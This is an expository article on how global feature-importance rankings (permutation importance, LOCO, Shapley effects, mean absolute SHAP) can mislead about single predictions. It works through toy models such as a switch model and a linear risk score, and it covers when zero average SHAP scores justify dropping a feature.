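# Global and instance-wise feature importance: why a ranking for the whole dataset can mislead about a single case

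## What importance scores measure for a dataset and for one case

Feature importance scores measure how much a predictive model depends on each of its inputs. The model is a function $f$, fitted to past data, that takes a list of numbers $x = (x_1, \dots, x_d)$, the features, and returns a prediction. For a hospital patient, the features might be age, blood pressure and number of earlier admissions, and the prediction might be the risk of death. Many models are too large for a person to read. *Explainable AI for Trees* (Lundberg, Erion and colleagues, 2019) predicts deaths among 14,407 people in the United States with a model that adds up the outputs of 6,765 small decision trees. A post-hoc explainer leaves the trained model unchanged and works out which features its outputs depend on, usually by changing or withholding inputs and recording how the output changes.

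Global importance gives each feature one score for a whole dataset or population. Instance-wise importance, which many papers call local importance, gives each feature one score for a single sample, and these scores may be quite different for another sample. The mortality model has 79 features, so its global explanation is a list of 79 numbers, while its instance-wise explanations fill a table of more than a million numbers.

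The distinction between global and instance-wise importance is older than most of the methods for scoring importance. Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues (2009), in *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions*, objected that feature selection, the usual way of finding useful inputs, takes "an ensemble view" and gives no answer for an individual case. Their example is a classifier that separates points inside a triangle from points outside it. The two coordinates matter equally over the whole dataset, but along two of the triangle's edges the classification depends almost entirely on one coordinate. Both contribute only along the hypotenuse and at the corners. Chen, Song and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Explain*, introduced the term "instancewise feature selection" and contrasted it with ordinary feature selection, which yields a global importance for the whole dataset.

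"Global" has a second sense, which causes some confusion. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (Camburu, 2020) uses the word for explainers that describe a model's whole inner working, for instance by compressing a neural network into a decision tree. Such a tree also gives an explanation, perhaps an inaccurate one, for every case, which a feature ranking for a dataset does not.

### Scores for a whole dataset

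Permutation importance scrambles one feature and measures the damage. An analyst shuffles that feature's column in a test set, so that each sample receives some other sample's value, and records how far the model's error rises. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, write this as a ratio, which they call model reliance:

$$\mathrm{MR}_j(f) = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,L\big(f(X'_j, X_{-j}),\, Y\big)}{\mathbb{E}\,L\big(f(X),\, Y\big)}$$

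Here $L$ is the loss (a measure of error), $Y$ is the true outcome, $X_{-j}$ is all the features except $j$, and $X'_j$ is a value of feature $j$ from an unrelated sample. A ratio of 1 means that scrambling the feature leaves the error unchanged, and a ratio of 2 means that the error doubles.

Leave-one-covariate-out importance, or LOCO, withholds the feature from training instead:

$$\psi_j = \mathbb{E}\big[\,\ell(\mu_{-j}(X_{-j}), Y) - \ell(\mu(X), Y)\,\big]$$

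where $\ell$ is again a loss, $\mu$ is the model with every feature and $\mu_{-j}$ a second model, fitted without feature $j$. Up to scaling, according to *Disentangled Feature Importance* (2025), this is a nonparametric version of $R^2$, the share of variance that a regression explains. The refitting matters. If two columns are copies of each other, dropping either one costs nothing, and LOCO gives both a score of zero even if the original model leans heavily on one of them. Permutation keeps the model fixed and would expose that reliance.

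LOCO can also measure a feature's importance for a single case. *Distribution-Free Predictive Inference For Regression* (2016), which proposed the method, uses the extra error at one new sample when feature $j$ is left out, $|Y - \hat\mu_{-j}(X)| - |Y - \hat\mu(X)|$, as a local measure and its mean or median over samples as a global one. One simulation had 1,000 samples and six features, of which one affected the outcome only when its value was negative and another only when its value was positive. For these two features, the prediction intervals for the extra error lay above zero in just those ranges. A single average would have hidden this pattern. The guarantee behind the intervals holds on average over samples, not at each point, so the local measure is only a rough guide to a single case.

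Removing features one at a time copes badly with redundancy, as the copied columns show. The Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players, goes through every combination instead. If $v(S)$ is the worth of a set $S$ of features, the share of feature $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{d} \sum_{S \subseteq \{1,\dots,d\} \setminus \{i\}} \binom{d-1}{|S|}^{-1} \big[\, v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S) \,\big]$$

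To calculate the score for feature $i$, we add it to every possible set of the other features and record how much the set's worth changes each time. We average these changes over sets of the same size, then average the results over the sizes.

Shapley effects apply this rule to variance. The worth of $S$ is $\mathrm{Var}(\mathbb{E}[f(X) \mid X_S]) / \mathrm{Var}(f(X))$, the fraction of the output's variance that the features in $S$ account for by themselves. *Shapley effects for sensitivity analysis with correlated inputs* (2017) points out that the resulting shares are easy to rank because they are never negative and add up to one. However, *High-dimensional reliability-oriented Shapley effects estimation* (2026) warns that an input with no effect on the output can still receive a positive share if it is correlated with an input that does have an effect.

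### Scores for one prediction

The gradient gives the model's slope at the sample with respect to each feature, $\partial f / \partial x_i$. For classifiers, Baehrens and colleagues defined it as the slope of the predicted class probability. A steep slope means that a small change in the feature would shift the prediction quickly, and the sign shows whether increasing the feature would raise or lower it. Where the probability is flat, every slope is zero, even for features whose values placed the sample in that flat region.

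LIME uses a wider neighbourhood. It generates artificial samples around the case, records the model's prediction for each, and fits a simple linear model $g$ whose coefficients serve as the attributions. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) expresses this as choosing the $g$ that minimises $L(f, g, \pi_x) + \Omega(g)$. The first term measures the mismatch between $g$ and the original model $f$, weighted by closeness to the case through $\pi_x$, and the second penalises complexity in $g$. The user has to choose the width of the neighbourhood, which *Regional Explanations* (Amoukou and Brunel, 2026) lists as a weakness because the width is hard to tune when there are many features. The paper adds that random sampling makes repeated runs disagree.

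SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced, applies the Shapley formula to a single prediction. It needs a value function for partial knowledge of the case, and Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg (2025), in *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values*, define the two that researchers use:

$$v^{\text{int}}_x(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(x_S, X_{S^c})\big], \qquad v^{\text{obs}}_x(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S\big]$$

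Both versions keep the features in $S$ at the case's values. The interventional version, $v^{\text{int}}$, fills in the other features ($S^c$) from a background distribution, whether or not they fit the known values. The observational version, $v^{\text{obs}}$, draws them only from samples that match the case on $S$. This sampling is difficult, so most practical work uses the interventional version. With either version, the SHAP values of a case add up to the difference between its prediction and the average prediction, a property Lundberg and Lee call local accuracy.

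*Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (Lundberg, Erion and Lee, 2018) illustrates the arithmetic with a toy disease score, which is 80 for a patient with both fever and cough and 0 for everybody else. If all four combinations of symptoms are equally common, the average score is 20. For a patient with both symptoms, learning of the fever first raises the expected score from 20 to 40, and learning of the cough then raises it to 80, so fever gets 20 points and cough gets 40. In the other order, the amounts swap. Averaging over the two orders gives each symptom 30 points, which together make up the 60-point difference between the average score and this patient's score. Lundberg, Erion and Lee also asked 34 people to divide those 60 points as they saw fit, and the even split was the most common answer.

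Instance-wise feature selection returns a short list of features, while the other methods return scores. For each sample $x$, the explainer of Chen and colleagues picks a set $S$ of $k$ features, which may differ from one sample to the next. The selection rule as a whole maximises the mutual information $I(X_S; Y)$ between the chosen features and the model's response $Y$, which measures how much knowing the features reduces uncertainty about the response. The best list for a given sample makes the model's response easiest to predict, meaning that it minimises the expected value of $\log 1/P(Y \mid x_S)$.

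SHAP values have in turn become the raw material of a popular global score, mean absolute SHAP:

$$\bar\phi_i = \mathbb{E}_x\,|\phi_i(x)|$$

Taking absolute values keeps positive and negative contributions from cancelling across samples. Bhattacharjee and colleagues list studies from many sciences that sort or discard features by this average. However, the average combines how often a feature matters with how much it matters, so a feature that moves every prediction by one point gets the same score as a feature that moves one prediction in a hundred by 100 points. In the mortality model, Lundberg and colleagues plotted one dot per person and found long tails for many medical tests, so features with low global importance could be extremely important for particular people.

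Scores for a dataset and for a single case can be calculated in similar ways. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, describe 26 explanation methods by three choices: how to remove a feature, which behaviour of the model to track, and how to summarise the results. Shapley effects and the observational form of SHAP remove features in the same way and both use the Shapley summary. They differ only in the behaviour they track: Shapley effects use the variance in the output explained across the dataset, while SHAP uses the expected prediction for one case. Explained variance cannot fall as features are added, but an expected prediction can rise or fall. A SHAP value can therefore be negative, and, as Amoukou and Brunel stress, a feature's effects in different subsets can cancel, leaving a value near zero for a feature that influenced the prediction.

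### A linear model with two features

The two kinds of score already come apart in a model with no interactions at all. Let $f(x) = b + w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2$. Under the interventional value function, adding feature $i$ to any set replaces its average contribution, $w_i \mathbb{E}[X_i]$, with its actual one, $w_i x_i$. The change is the same whichever set it joins, so the Shapley average is simply

$$\phi_i(x) = w_i\,(x_i - \mathbb{E}[X_i]), \qquad \bar\phi_i = |w_i| \cdot \mathbb{E}\,\big|X_i - \mathbb{E}[X_i]\big|$$

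The coefficient $w_i$ is the same for everyone, but the feature's contribution $\phi_i$ varies from person to person. A feature's mean absolute SHAP value is the size of its coefficient times its mean absolute deviation. The formula for $\phi_i$ is a corollary in Lundberg and Lee, who give $b$ as the starting point to which the contributions add. In general the starting point is the average prediction, which equals $b$ only if the products of each coefficient and its feature's mean sum to zero. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020) states the same idea for models in general: a feature receives strong relevance only if the output is sensitive to it and its value differs from a reference value.

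Suppose a risk score adds 0.4 points per year of age and 2 points per earlier admission. A quarter of the patients are 40, half are 50 and a quarter are 60. Nine in ten have no earlier admissions, one in ten has five, and admissions are independent of age. The average score is 21. Suppose also that the true outcome is the score plus random noise with variance 2, and that the loss is squared error.

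| Score | Age | Earlier admissions |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient, and gradient for every patient | 0.4 | 2 |
| Permutation (model reliance) | 9 | 10 |
| LOCO | 8 | 9 |
| Shapley effect | 47% | 53% |
| Mean absolute SHAP | 2.0 | 1.8 |
| SHAP, patient aged 60, no admissions | +4 | −1 |
| SHAP, patient aged 50, no admissions | 0 | −1 |
| SHAP, patient aged 60, five admissions | +4 | +9 |

The global scores disagree about which feature matters most. Permutation, LOCO and Shapley effects put admissions first. All three rest on squared quantities here, which give extra weight to the few patients with five admissions. Mean absolute SHAP puts age first, yet age makes the larger contribution for only 45% of patients, those aged 40 or 60 with no earlier admissions. The gradient is an instance-wise score, but it is correctly identical for every patient because the model is linear. It also depends on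 units. Measuring age in decades raises its coefficient to 4, above that of admissions, but leaves every SHAP value unchanged.

### Three questions under one word

People use "importance" to mean what a model uses on average, what a particular prediction depended on, or what causes the outcome in the world.

Permutation importance, Shapley effects and mean absolute SHAP measure how much a model uses each feature on average, though each defines "use" differently. Gradients, LIME, SHAP values and instance-wise selection describe a single prediction. If a 50-year-old with no admissions asked why her score is 20, the mean absolute SHAP ranking would give her a false answer, because it puts age first and her age did not change her score. LOCO doesn't fit fully into either group. Because it refits the model, it measures what a feature adds to the predictions that the data can support, and reveals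 little about how one particular model works.

None of these scores alone can establish what drives the outcome. Fisher and colleagues prefer the term "model reliance" partly for this reason, since the literature also uses "variable importance" for inference about the process behind the data. They also point out that several models can predict almost equally well while relying on different features. They propose reporting the range from the lowest to the highest reliance on a feature among all models of a given class whose accuracy is close to that of a reference model, because a ranking from one model gives only a single point in that range.

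Even a faithful explanation of one prediction can mislead about causes. Camburu retells the case of a pneumonia dataset in which patients with a history of asthma died less often than others. These patients were at higher risk, so they had received faster and closer attention. A model can learn from such records that asthma lowers the risk of death, and a good instance-wise explainer would then correctly show that asthma lowered an asthmatic patient's predicted risk. A doctor who took this for a fact about pneumonia might withdraw the care that had produced the lower death rate.

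## How a correct global ranking can be wrong for an individual

A global ranking can mislead about a single prediction even when every score in it is exact and nobody reads it as a statement about causes. The trouble comes from averaging. Most global scores, as *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings* (2024) points out, are a sample average of scores on individual data points:

$$\hat\phi_j = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} s_j^i$$

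where $s_j^i$ is the score of feature $j$ for sample $i$, such as the extra error in LOCO or the size of the SHAP value in mean absolute SHAP.

In *Inherent Inconsistencies of Feature Importance*, Harel, Obolski and Gilad-Bachrach (2022) require a feature's global importance to equal the expected value of its local importances. They argue that it would be confusing if age were crucial to a loan-repayment model globally but played no part in the prediction for any particular borrower. The requirement rules this out, because a feature with a high average importance must matter to the prediction for at least one borrower, but it doesn't determine which borrowers those are.

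Some scores cannot meet the requirement. Harel and colleagues proved this for marginal contribution importance, which is the largest gain a feature brings when added to any set of other features. Suppose that for half the samples, a feature adds 1 on its own and 0 once a second feature is known, and that for the other half, these two gains are reversed. The largest gain is then 1 for every sample, so the local scores average 1. But each of the two gains averages ½ over the whole dataset, so the global score is ½. The examples that follow avoid this problem by using plain averages.

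### Two features that tie only on average

*Ceteris-paribus Oscillations*, a textbook chapter on explaining single predictions, gives a small example with the model $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 x_2$, where both features take values between 0 and 1. A feature's score for one sample is the average absolute change in the prediction when its value is replaced with others from its distribution and the other feature stays fixed.

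At the point $(0, 1)$ the prediction is 0. Replacing $x_1$ with some value $z$ changes the prediction to $z$, so $x_1$ scores ½ if the values are uniformly distributed. Replacing $x_2$ changes nothing, because the product is still 0, so $x_2$ scores 0. The global scores, averaged over the whole square, are both 1/6 because the formula is symmetric in the two features.

The tie is correct, yet it describes almost no sample. At a general point $(a, b)$ the two scores are

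$$s_1 = b\,(a^2 - a + \tfrac12), \qquad s_2 = a\,(b^2 - b + \tfrac12), \qquad s_1 - s_2 = (b - a)(\tfrac12 - ab)$$

The difference is zero only on the line $a = b$ and the curve $ab = \tfrac12$, which have no area. Everywhere else, one feature matters more. For instance, at $(0.2, 0.8)$, $x_1$ scores 0.272, four times as much as $x_2$, which scores 0.068. At $(0.8, 0.2)$ the scores swap.

### The switch model

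In the product model, the importance of each feature changes gradually from point to point. Amoukou and Brunel use a model in which it changes abruptly. Six independent features are uniform on $[-1, 1]$, and

$$f(X) = \begin{cases} X_1 + X_2 & \text{if } X_6 \le 0 \\ X_3 + X_4 & \text{if } X_6 > 0 \end{cases}$$

In this switch model, the switching feature $X_6$ determines which formula applies to a sample. The active features, those in that formula, are $X_1$ and $X_2$ if $X_6 \le 0$, and $X_3$ and $X_4$ otherwise. $X_5$ has no effect on the output.

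The outcome is the model's own output without noise, so a model with all six features makes no errors. The squared-error LOCO score for one sample is therefore the squared gap between the output and the best prediction that the other five features allow:

$$\Delta_j(x) = \big(f(x) - \mathbb{E}[f(X) \mid X_{-j} = x_{-j}]\big)^2$$

Take a sample with $X_6 \le 0$, so that the output is $x_1 + x_2$.

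- Without $X_1$, the best guess for its value is its mean, 0. The prediction becomes $x_2$, and the score is $x_1^2$. The mean square of a uniform variable on $[-1, 1]$ is 1/3, so $X_1$ averages 1/3 over samples of this kind. $X_2$ gets the same by symmetry.
- Without $X_3$, $X_4$ or $X_5$, the prediction stays exactly right, and the score is 0.
- Without $X_6$, nobody can tell which formula applies. The best prediction lies halfway between the two sums, so the score is $\tfrac14 (x_1 + x_2 - x_3 - x_4)^2$. The four squares average 1/3 each and the cross terms average zero, which gives $\tfrac14 \cdot \tfrac43 = \tfrac13$.

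The average scores for these samples are (1/3, 1/3, 0, 0, 0, 1/3). On the other side of the switch they are (0, 0, 1/3, 1/3, 0, 1/3). Half the samples lie on each side, so the global scores are (1/6, 1/6, 1/6, 1/6, 0, 1/3).

The global ranking is correct for the population. Withholding any one of the first four features raises the mean squared error by 1/6, and withholding $X_6$ raises it by twice as much. But the ranking does not match any individual sample, because it gives the first four features equal, moderate importance, while in every sample at least two of them have exactly zero importance.

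Leaving out $X_6$, Amoukou and Brunel counted how many of each sample's two active features appeared among a method's top two. Global LOCO's top two included 50% of them. Any fixed pair from $X_1$ to $X_4$ would average the same, but $X_1$ and $X_2$ would be entirely right for half the samples and entirely wrong for the rest, while $X_1$ and $X_3$ would get one feature right for every sample. Scoring each sample separately does not fully solve the problem, since SHAP values can still assign importance to $X_3$ and $X_4$ in samples that use $X_1 + X_2$.

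The scores for one side of the switch are also averages. The side determines which features can matter, but how much each one matters varies between samples on that side. For example, a sample with $x_1 = 0.9$, $x_2 = 0.1$, $x_3 = -0.4$, $x_4 = 0.4$ and a negative $x_6$ has LOCO scores of 0.81 for $X_1$, 0.01 for $X_2$ and 0.25 for $X_6$.

### When one sample in twenty uses the other formula

When the split is even, $X_3$ and $X_4$ tie with $X_1$ and $X_2$ in the global ranking, which at least warns the reader, but a lopsided split removes this tie. Suppose the switch point moves from 0 to 0.9, so that only 5% of samples use $X_3 + X_4$. If $p$ is the share of these samples, the same derivation gives global scores of $(1-p)/3$ for $X_1$ and $X_2$, $p/3$ for $X_3$ and $X_4$, and $\tfrac43 p(1-p)$ for $X_6$.

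| Average LOCO score | $X_1$, $X_2$ (each) | $X_3$, $X_4$ (each) | $X_5$ | $X_6$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Samples using $X_1 + X_2$ (95%) | 0.333 | 0 | 0 | 0.003 |
| Samples using $X_3 + X_4$ (5%) | 0 | 0.333 | 0 | 1.203 |
| All samples | 0.317 | 0.017 | 0 | 0.063 |

Leaving $X_6$ aside, the global top two are now $X_1$ and $X_2$. Both are correct for 95% of samples, and neither is correct for the other 5%. Checking the ranking against the true active features would therefore give a mean accuracy of 95%. This is an average of 100% for one group and 0% for the other, but it could be mistaken for a small error that occasionally affects anyone. Collecting more data would not help, because these scores contain no estimation error. The mean accuracy also rises as the minority shrinks. At $p = 0.01$ it is 99%, although the minority's accuracy is still zero.

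The global ranking is even more misleading about the switching feature, $X_6$. Without $X_6$, the best prediction is 95% of the first sum plus 5% of the second. This is almost right for the majority and almost entirely wrong for the minority, so the average score of $X_6$ is 361 times higher in the minority. $X_6$ is by far the most important feature for minority samples, but it ranks third globally, with a fifth of the score of $X_1$. An explanation of a minority case based on the global ranking would leave out the two features in its formula and understate the importance of the feature that placed it in the minority.

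### Other ways for an average to lose the individual

Two features interact when the effect of one depends on the value of the other, and switching is an extreme form of this. The product model has an interaction but no switch. Its slope in $x_1$ is $x_2$, which can be anything from 0 to 1, so the average slope of ½ is right only for samples with $x_2 = ½$. In *Peeking Inside the Black Box*, Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues (2013) warned that an average curve can hide such differences. They proposed individual conditional expectation plots, which draw one curve per sample to show how its prediction changes as one feature varies. *Decomposing Global Feature Effects Based on Feature Interactions* (2023) uses the term "aggregation bias" for the information lost by averaging such curves, and gives interactions as the usual cause.

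Signs can make the loss total. Molnar, König and colleagues (2020), in *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models*, simulated 1,000 observations from

$$Y = 3X_1 - 6X_2 + 12X_2 \cdot \mathbb{1}(X_3 \ge 0) + \epsilon$$

where the features are independent and uniform on $[-1, 1]$, $\epsilon$ is random noise, and $\mathbb{1}(X_3 \ge 0)$ equals 1 when $X_3$ is zero or more and 0 otherwise. The slope in $X_2$ is $+6$ for half the samples and $-6$ for the other half, and the average is zero. Molnar and colleagues fitted a random forest to the data, and its average curve for $X_2$ was almost flat, although the individual curves ran steeply up or down. By average signed slope, $X_1$ beats $X_2$ by 3 to 0. Yet in the formula itself $X_2$ has twice the slope of $X_1$ for every single sample, so this ranking is wrong about everyone.

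Taking absolute values or squares before averaging prevents the cancellation but loses the direction of the effect. In another small example from Amoukou and Brunel, the prediction is $X_2$ when $X_1 \ge 0$ and $-X_2$ when $X_1 < 0$. Both features have a squared LOCO score of $x_2^2$ in either case. This is a reasonable measure of how much each feature matters, but it is the same for a person whose prediction rises with $X_2$ and for one whose prediction falls. Methods that cluster samples by importance therefore cannot use it to tell the two groups apart. *RHALE* (2023) keeps the signed average and also reports the standard deviation of the individual effects. A zero average means that the feature has no effect if the standard deviation is also zero, and that opposite effects have cancelled if it is not.

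Even when no positive and negative effects cancel, a global ranking has to weigh rare large effects against common small ones. Suppose feature A shifts every prediction by 1 point, while feature B shifts one prediction in 50 by 40 points and leaves the others unchanged. Each row of this table is a correct global summary.

| Global summary | Feature A | Feature B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute effect | 1 | 0.8 |
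| Mean squared effect | 1 | 32 |
| Median absolute effect | 1 | 0 |
| Largest absolute effect | 1 | 40 |
| Average share of each individual's total | 98% | 2% |
| Share of the population's total | 56% | 44% |

A is the whole explanation for 49 people in 50, but for the remaining one, B outweighs it by 40 to 1. No single ranking suits both groups, so the choice of summary determines which group the ranking is wrong for. The documentation for SHAP's *beeswarm plot* notes that the default order, by mean absolute SHAP value, favours broad average impact over rare but large impacts. It suggests sorting by the largest absolute value instead to find features with high impacts for individual people. *AICO* (2025), by contrast, uses a global score that is the median, over a test set, of the accuracy lost at each sample when the feature is masked. A median resists outliers, but it can also miss common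 effects. In the evenly split switch model, each of the first four features has a LOCO score of zero for half the samples, so all four would have a median of zero.

The last two rows of the table follow Georgiades and Varnava (2026), in *CAS*, who divide the effect of several interventions on a real outcome among those interventions. They report both averages because an intervention "may be modest but frequently important, or rare but very large". Their simulations also show that a simple accuracy count can hide errors in the shares. With three interventions whose true effects were known, they gave every individual the same shares, based on average effects. This method correctly identified the individual's most important intervention 76% of the time, close to the 80% for scores worked out individually, but its average error in the shares was about twice as large (0.213 against 0.107).

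Even without interactions between features, a correct global ranking can be wrong for an individual with an unusual feature value. In the linear risk score based on age and earlier admissions, mean absolute SHAP ranks age first, but five admissions are so unusual that they add 9 points to a 60-year-old's score, while age adds 4. *Feature Importance versus Feature Influence and What It Signifies for Explainable AI* (2023) uses "importance" only for the coefficient, which is fixed, and "influence" for the SHAP value, which depends on the case. The idea goes back to 1982, according to *Explaining dimensionality reduction results using Shapley values* (2021), when Achen described a feature's "situational importance" as its contribution in a given case minus its expected contribution.

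### When the global ranking is safe for individuals

A ranking for the whole dataset fits individuals when importance varies little from one sample to the next. According to Amoukou and Brunel, the average scores of a group of samples can serve as explanations for its members if the variance of every feature's score within the group is close to zero. A whole dataset may meet this condition.

For two features, Cantelli's inequality, a standard result in probability, turns this into a number. Let $D$ be the score of the globally higher feature minus that of the lower one, for a random sample. If $D$ has mean $\mu > 0$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, then

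$$P(D \le 0) \le \frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2 + \mu^2}$$

When the gap between the global scores is three times the standard deviation, the order therefore fails for at most 10% of samples. When the gap equals the standard deviation, the bound rises to 50%, which guarantees little. The bound can also be far above the actual failure rate. For $X_1$ and $X_3$ in the switch model with a 5% minority, $\mu$ is 0.3 and $\sigma^2$ is 0.11, so the bound is 55%, but the order fails for only 5% of samples. Even a small bound limits only the share of samples for which the order fails, and those samples may all belong to one recognisable group.

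Many researchers look at curves instead of scores. According to *Visualizing Variable Importance and Variable Interaction Effects in Machine Learning Models* (2021), the average curve is a useful summary only if the individual curves follow a similar pattern. In a simulation by Molnar and colleagues, all the curves for $X_1$ rose with only small variations, so little was lost by averaging them. The software package *Effector* (2024) automates this check with a heterogeneity score, which measures how much the individual curves differ from their average and determines whether one global curve is enough.

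Similar curves suggest that interactions are weak, but a global ranking can still be wrong for an individual. In the risk score, all patients have parallel curves because the model is linear, yet the ranking is wrong for the patient with five admissions. The average curve for admissions would work for her if she looked up her own number on it, but a ranking doesn't take that number into account. Before applying a ranking to a person, it is therefore better to check the spread of the scores themselves than the similarity of the curves.

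A stable global ranking can also mislead about an individual. *Stable and Faithful Explanations for Knowledge Tracing* (2026) tested global rankings for models that predict student performance and used three students to illustrate individual explanations. The paper cautions that even if a global ranking stays the same across different splits of the data, the attribution for a particular student may be unreliable. It treats the three students' explanations as hypotheses about the model. The switch model is a more extreme example, because its exact global scores would never change and would still be wrong for every case in the minority.

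In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) compared global and individual scores for features inside a language model. They used a sparse autoencoder to break down the internal activity of GPT-2, a small language model, into thousands of features, only a few of which are active at once. They trained a linear classifier to recognise positive and negative film reviews from these features and used SHAP to explain the classifier. For each of 100 sentences, they then switched off features one at a time and recorded how far this shifted GPT-2's next-word prediction towards "wonderful" or "awful".

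The size of a feature's SHAP value in the sentence had an average rank correlation of 0.41 with the size of the measured effect. The global scores had a correlation of −0.27, and the sentence's SHAP values did better in all 100 cases. Much of this gap arose because globally important features were often inactive in a given sentence, and switching off an inactive feature changes nothing. When Xie and Al-Moubayed kept only active features, the global scores did about as well as the sentence's SHAP values (0.29 against 0.20, a difference within the noise). With a second, nonlinear classifier, the global scores did clearly better (0.37 against 0.08).

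Even among active features, however, the global scores correlated negatively with the signed effects (−0.31), while the individual scores correlated weakly but positively (0.14). Xie and Al-Moubayed conclude that averaging destroys information about the direction of a feature's effect in a single case. None of these correlations is strong, and the experiment covers one small model and one task. Still, it suggests that a global ranking may order the active features tolerably well once somebody has identified them.

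### What a global ranking is for

Global rankings are still valid answers to questions about populations. Someone who maintains the data behind the evenly split switch model and can double-check only one column should choose $X_6$, because losing it reduces overall accuracy the most. The global ranking shows this, which no explanation of a single sample could do.

Harel and colleagues give two examples of people with questions of this sort: a scientist who wants to know the role of each gene in a disease, and an engineer who wants to monitor and debug a model. They contrast both with explaining how each feature contributed to one patient's diagnosis. *Marginal Contribution Feature Importance* (2020) makes a similar distinction and adds that scores well suited to explaining a model may be inadequate for learning about nature. A score that works for the engineer may therefore not work for the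 scientist. Ewald and Bothmann (2024), in *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference*, hold that global scores give insight into the process behind the data only under certain conditions, which differ by method.

The engineer still has to choose the right score. Permutation importance shows which features make the model accurate, while mean absolute SHAP shows which features the model relies on. Molnar and colleagues trained a model on 20 features of pure noise, with a target unrelated to any of them. The model overfitted, meaning it learned accidental patterns in its training data. On test data, every feature was irrelevant by permutation importance, because none helped to predict new cases. Mean absolute SHAP showed that the model was still using them.

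Scores over many cases can also reveal faults that are not visible in overall accuracy. Lundberg and colleagues trained a model to predict how long hospital procedures would take, and simulated three years of use. Partway through, they swapped the labels of two operating rooms. The swap was not noticeable in the model's overall error. They then used SHAP to divide the error among the features and plotted the share of one of the two rooms over time, which clearly showed when the mislabelling had begun.

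## What a small average score proves about a feature

A feature with a high average importance must matter to at least one prediction. Researchers often also assume that a feature with a low average matters to none and that they can drop it. They usually rank features by mean absolute SHAP and keep those at the top. Bhattacharjee and colleagues collected ten published examples. One team used this ranking to pick 20 of 48 medical measurements in a model of physiological age, and another used it to pick four of 32 features in a study of wastewater treatment. A third, predicting alcohol misuse from brain images, counted a feature as significant if its average was at least twice the mean for all features. Most of these teams wanted features to study more closely and were cautious about deleting the rest.

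Selecting features by their average score generally lacks statistical guarantees, as Zheng and Raskutti (2026) point out in *MinShap*. Bhattacharjee and colleagues examined the most favourable case for dropping a feature, when its average score is exactly zero. They found that under interventional SHAP, a feature can score zero at every data point and still change the model's predictions on that data.

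### Zero at every data point

Bhattacharjee and colleagues' main example has two features, with all the data on a ring in the plane. The output clearly varies with feature 1 around the ring, but the SHAP value of feature 1 is zero everywhere on it. They found this model with a linear program, which is possible because SHAP values are linear in the model's outputs. They divided the plane into cells and treated the output in each cell as an unknown. They required feature 1's SHAP value to be zero in every cell on the ring, and maximised the difference in output between two cells with the same value of feature 2.

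A grid of nine cells is enough to show the mechanism. Suppose that the data consist of four points in equal numbers, and that the model gives these outputs:

| | $x_1 = 0$ | $x_1 = 1$ | $x_1 = 2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x_2 = 2$ | 3 | 0 (data) | −3 |
| $x_2 = 1$ | −1 (data) | 0 | 1 (data) |
| $x_2 = 0$ | 3 | 0 (data) | −3 |

With two features, the Shapley formula for feature 1 is

$$\phi_1(x) = \tfrac12\big[v(\{1\}) - v(\varnothing)\big] + \tfrac12\big[f(x) - v(\{2\})\big]$$

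At the data point $(0, 1)$, the prediction is −1, while the average prediction, $v(\varnothing)$, is 0. If we fix $x_1 = 0$ and draw $x_2$ from the data, the output is 3 half the time and −1 half the time, so $v(\{1\}) = 1$. If we fix $x_2 = 1$ and draw $x_1$, the outputs average 0, so $v(\{2\}) = 0$. Learning $x_1$ first raises the expected prediction by 1, and learning it second lowers it by 1, so its SHAP value is zero. The same happens with the signs reversed at $(2, 1)$, and at the other two data points every term is zero.

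Feature 2 gets −1 at $(0, 1)$ and +1 at $(2, 1)$, so its mean absolute SHAP is 0.5. This ranks it above feature 1, even though feature 1 is enough to predict the output, which is exactly $x_1 - 1$ at all four data points. An analyst who dropped feature 1 would be left with feature 2, which equals 1 both when the prediction is −1 and when it is +1.

The error comes from the corners of the grid, where there are no samples. Interventional SHAP still evaluates the model there because it combines the $x_1$ of one sample with the $x_2$ of another. The training data do not constrain the model's outputs at these points, so the outputs can take values that make the terms cancel. Observational SHAP would avoid the corners and give all the credit to feature 1 here.

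These constructed models don't show how often ordinary training produces such a cancellation. But someone could create one deliberately. Bhattacharjee and colleagues cite 2020 work by Slack and others, who used SHAP's reliance on points outside the data to make an unfair model look fair.

### The extended support

The remedy is to look at SHAP values in the places where the model could hide its dependence. If $\mu$ is the distribution of the data and $\mu_i$ the distribution of feature $i$ alone, the extended distribution draws every feature independently:

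$$\mu^* = \mu_1 \times \mu_2 \times \dots \times \mu_d$$

Its support, called the extended support, contains every combination of values that the features take separately. In the grid example, it contains all nine cells.

Theorem 6 of Bhattacharjee and colleagues states that a feature is irrelevant throughout the extended support exactly when its SHAP value is zero throughout it:

$$f \text{ does not depend on } x_i \text{ on } \mathrm{supp}(\mu^*) \iff \phi_i(x) = 0 \text{ for all } x \in \mathrm{supp}(\mu^*)$$

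For two features, a few lines of algebra prove the harder direction. If $\phi_1$ is zero, the Shapley formula rearranges to

$$f(x_1, x_2) = v_2(x_2) - v_1(x_1) + v_\varnothing$$

where $v_1(x_1)$ is the average output with $x_1$ fixed, and $v_2(x_2)$ the average with $x_2$ fixed. Now hold $x_1$ fixed and average both sides over $x_2$. The left side becomes $v_1(x_1)$, so $2v_1(x_1)$ equals a constant. Then $v_1$ does not vary with $x_1$, and neither does $f$. The averaging step uses the equation at every pairing of $x_1$ with an observed $x_2$, including pairings that never occur in the data, which is why zeros at the data points alone are not enough.

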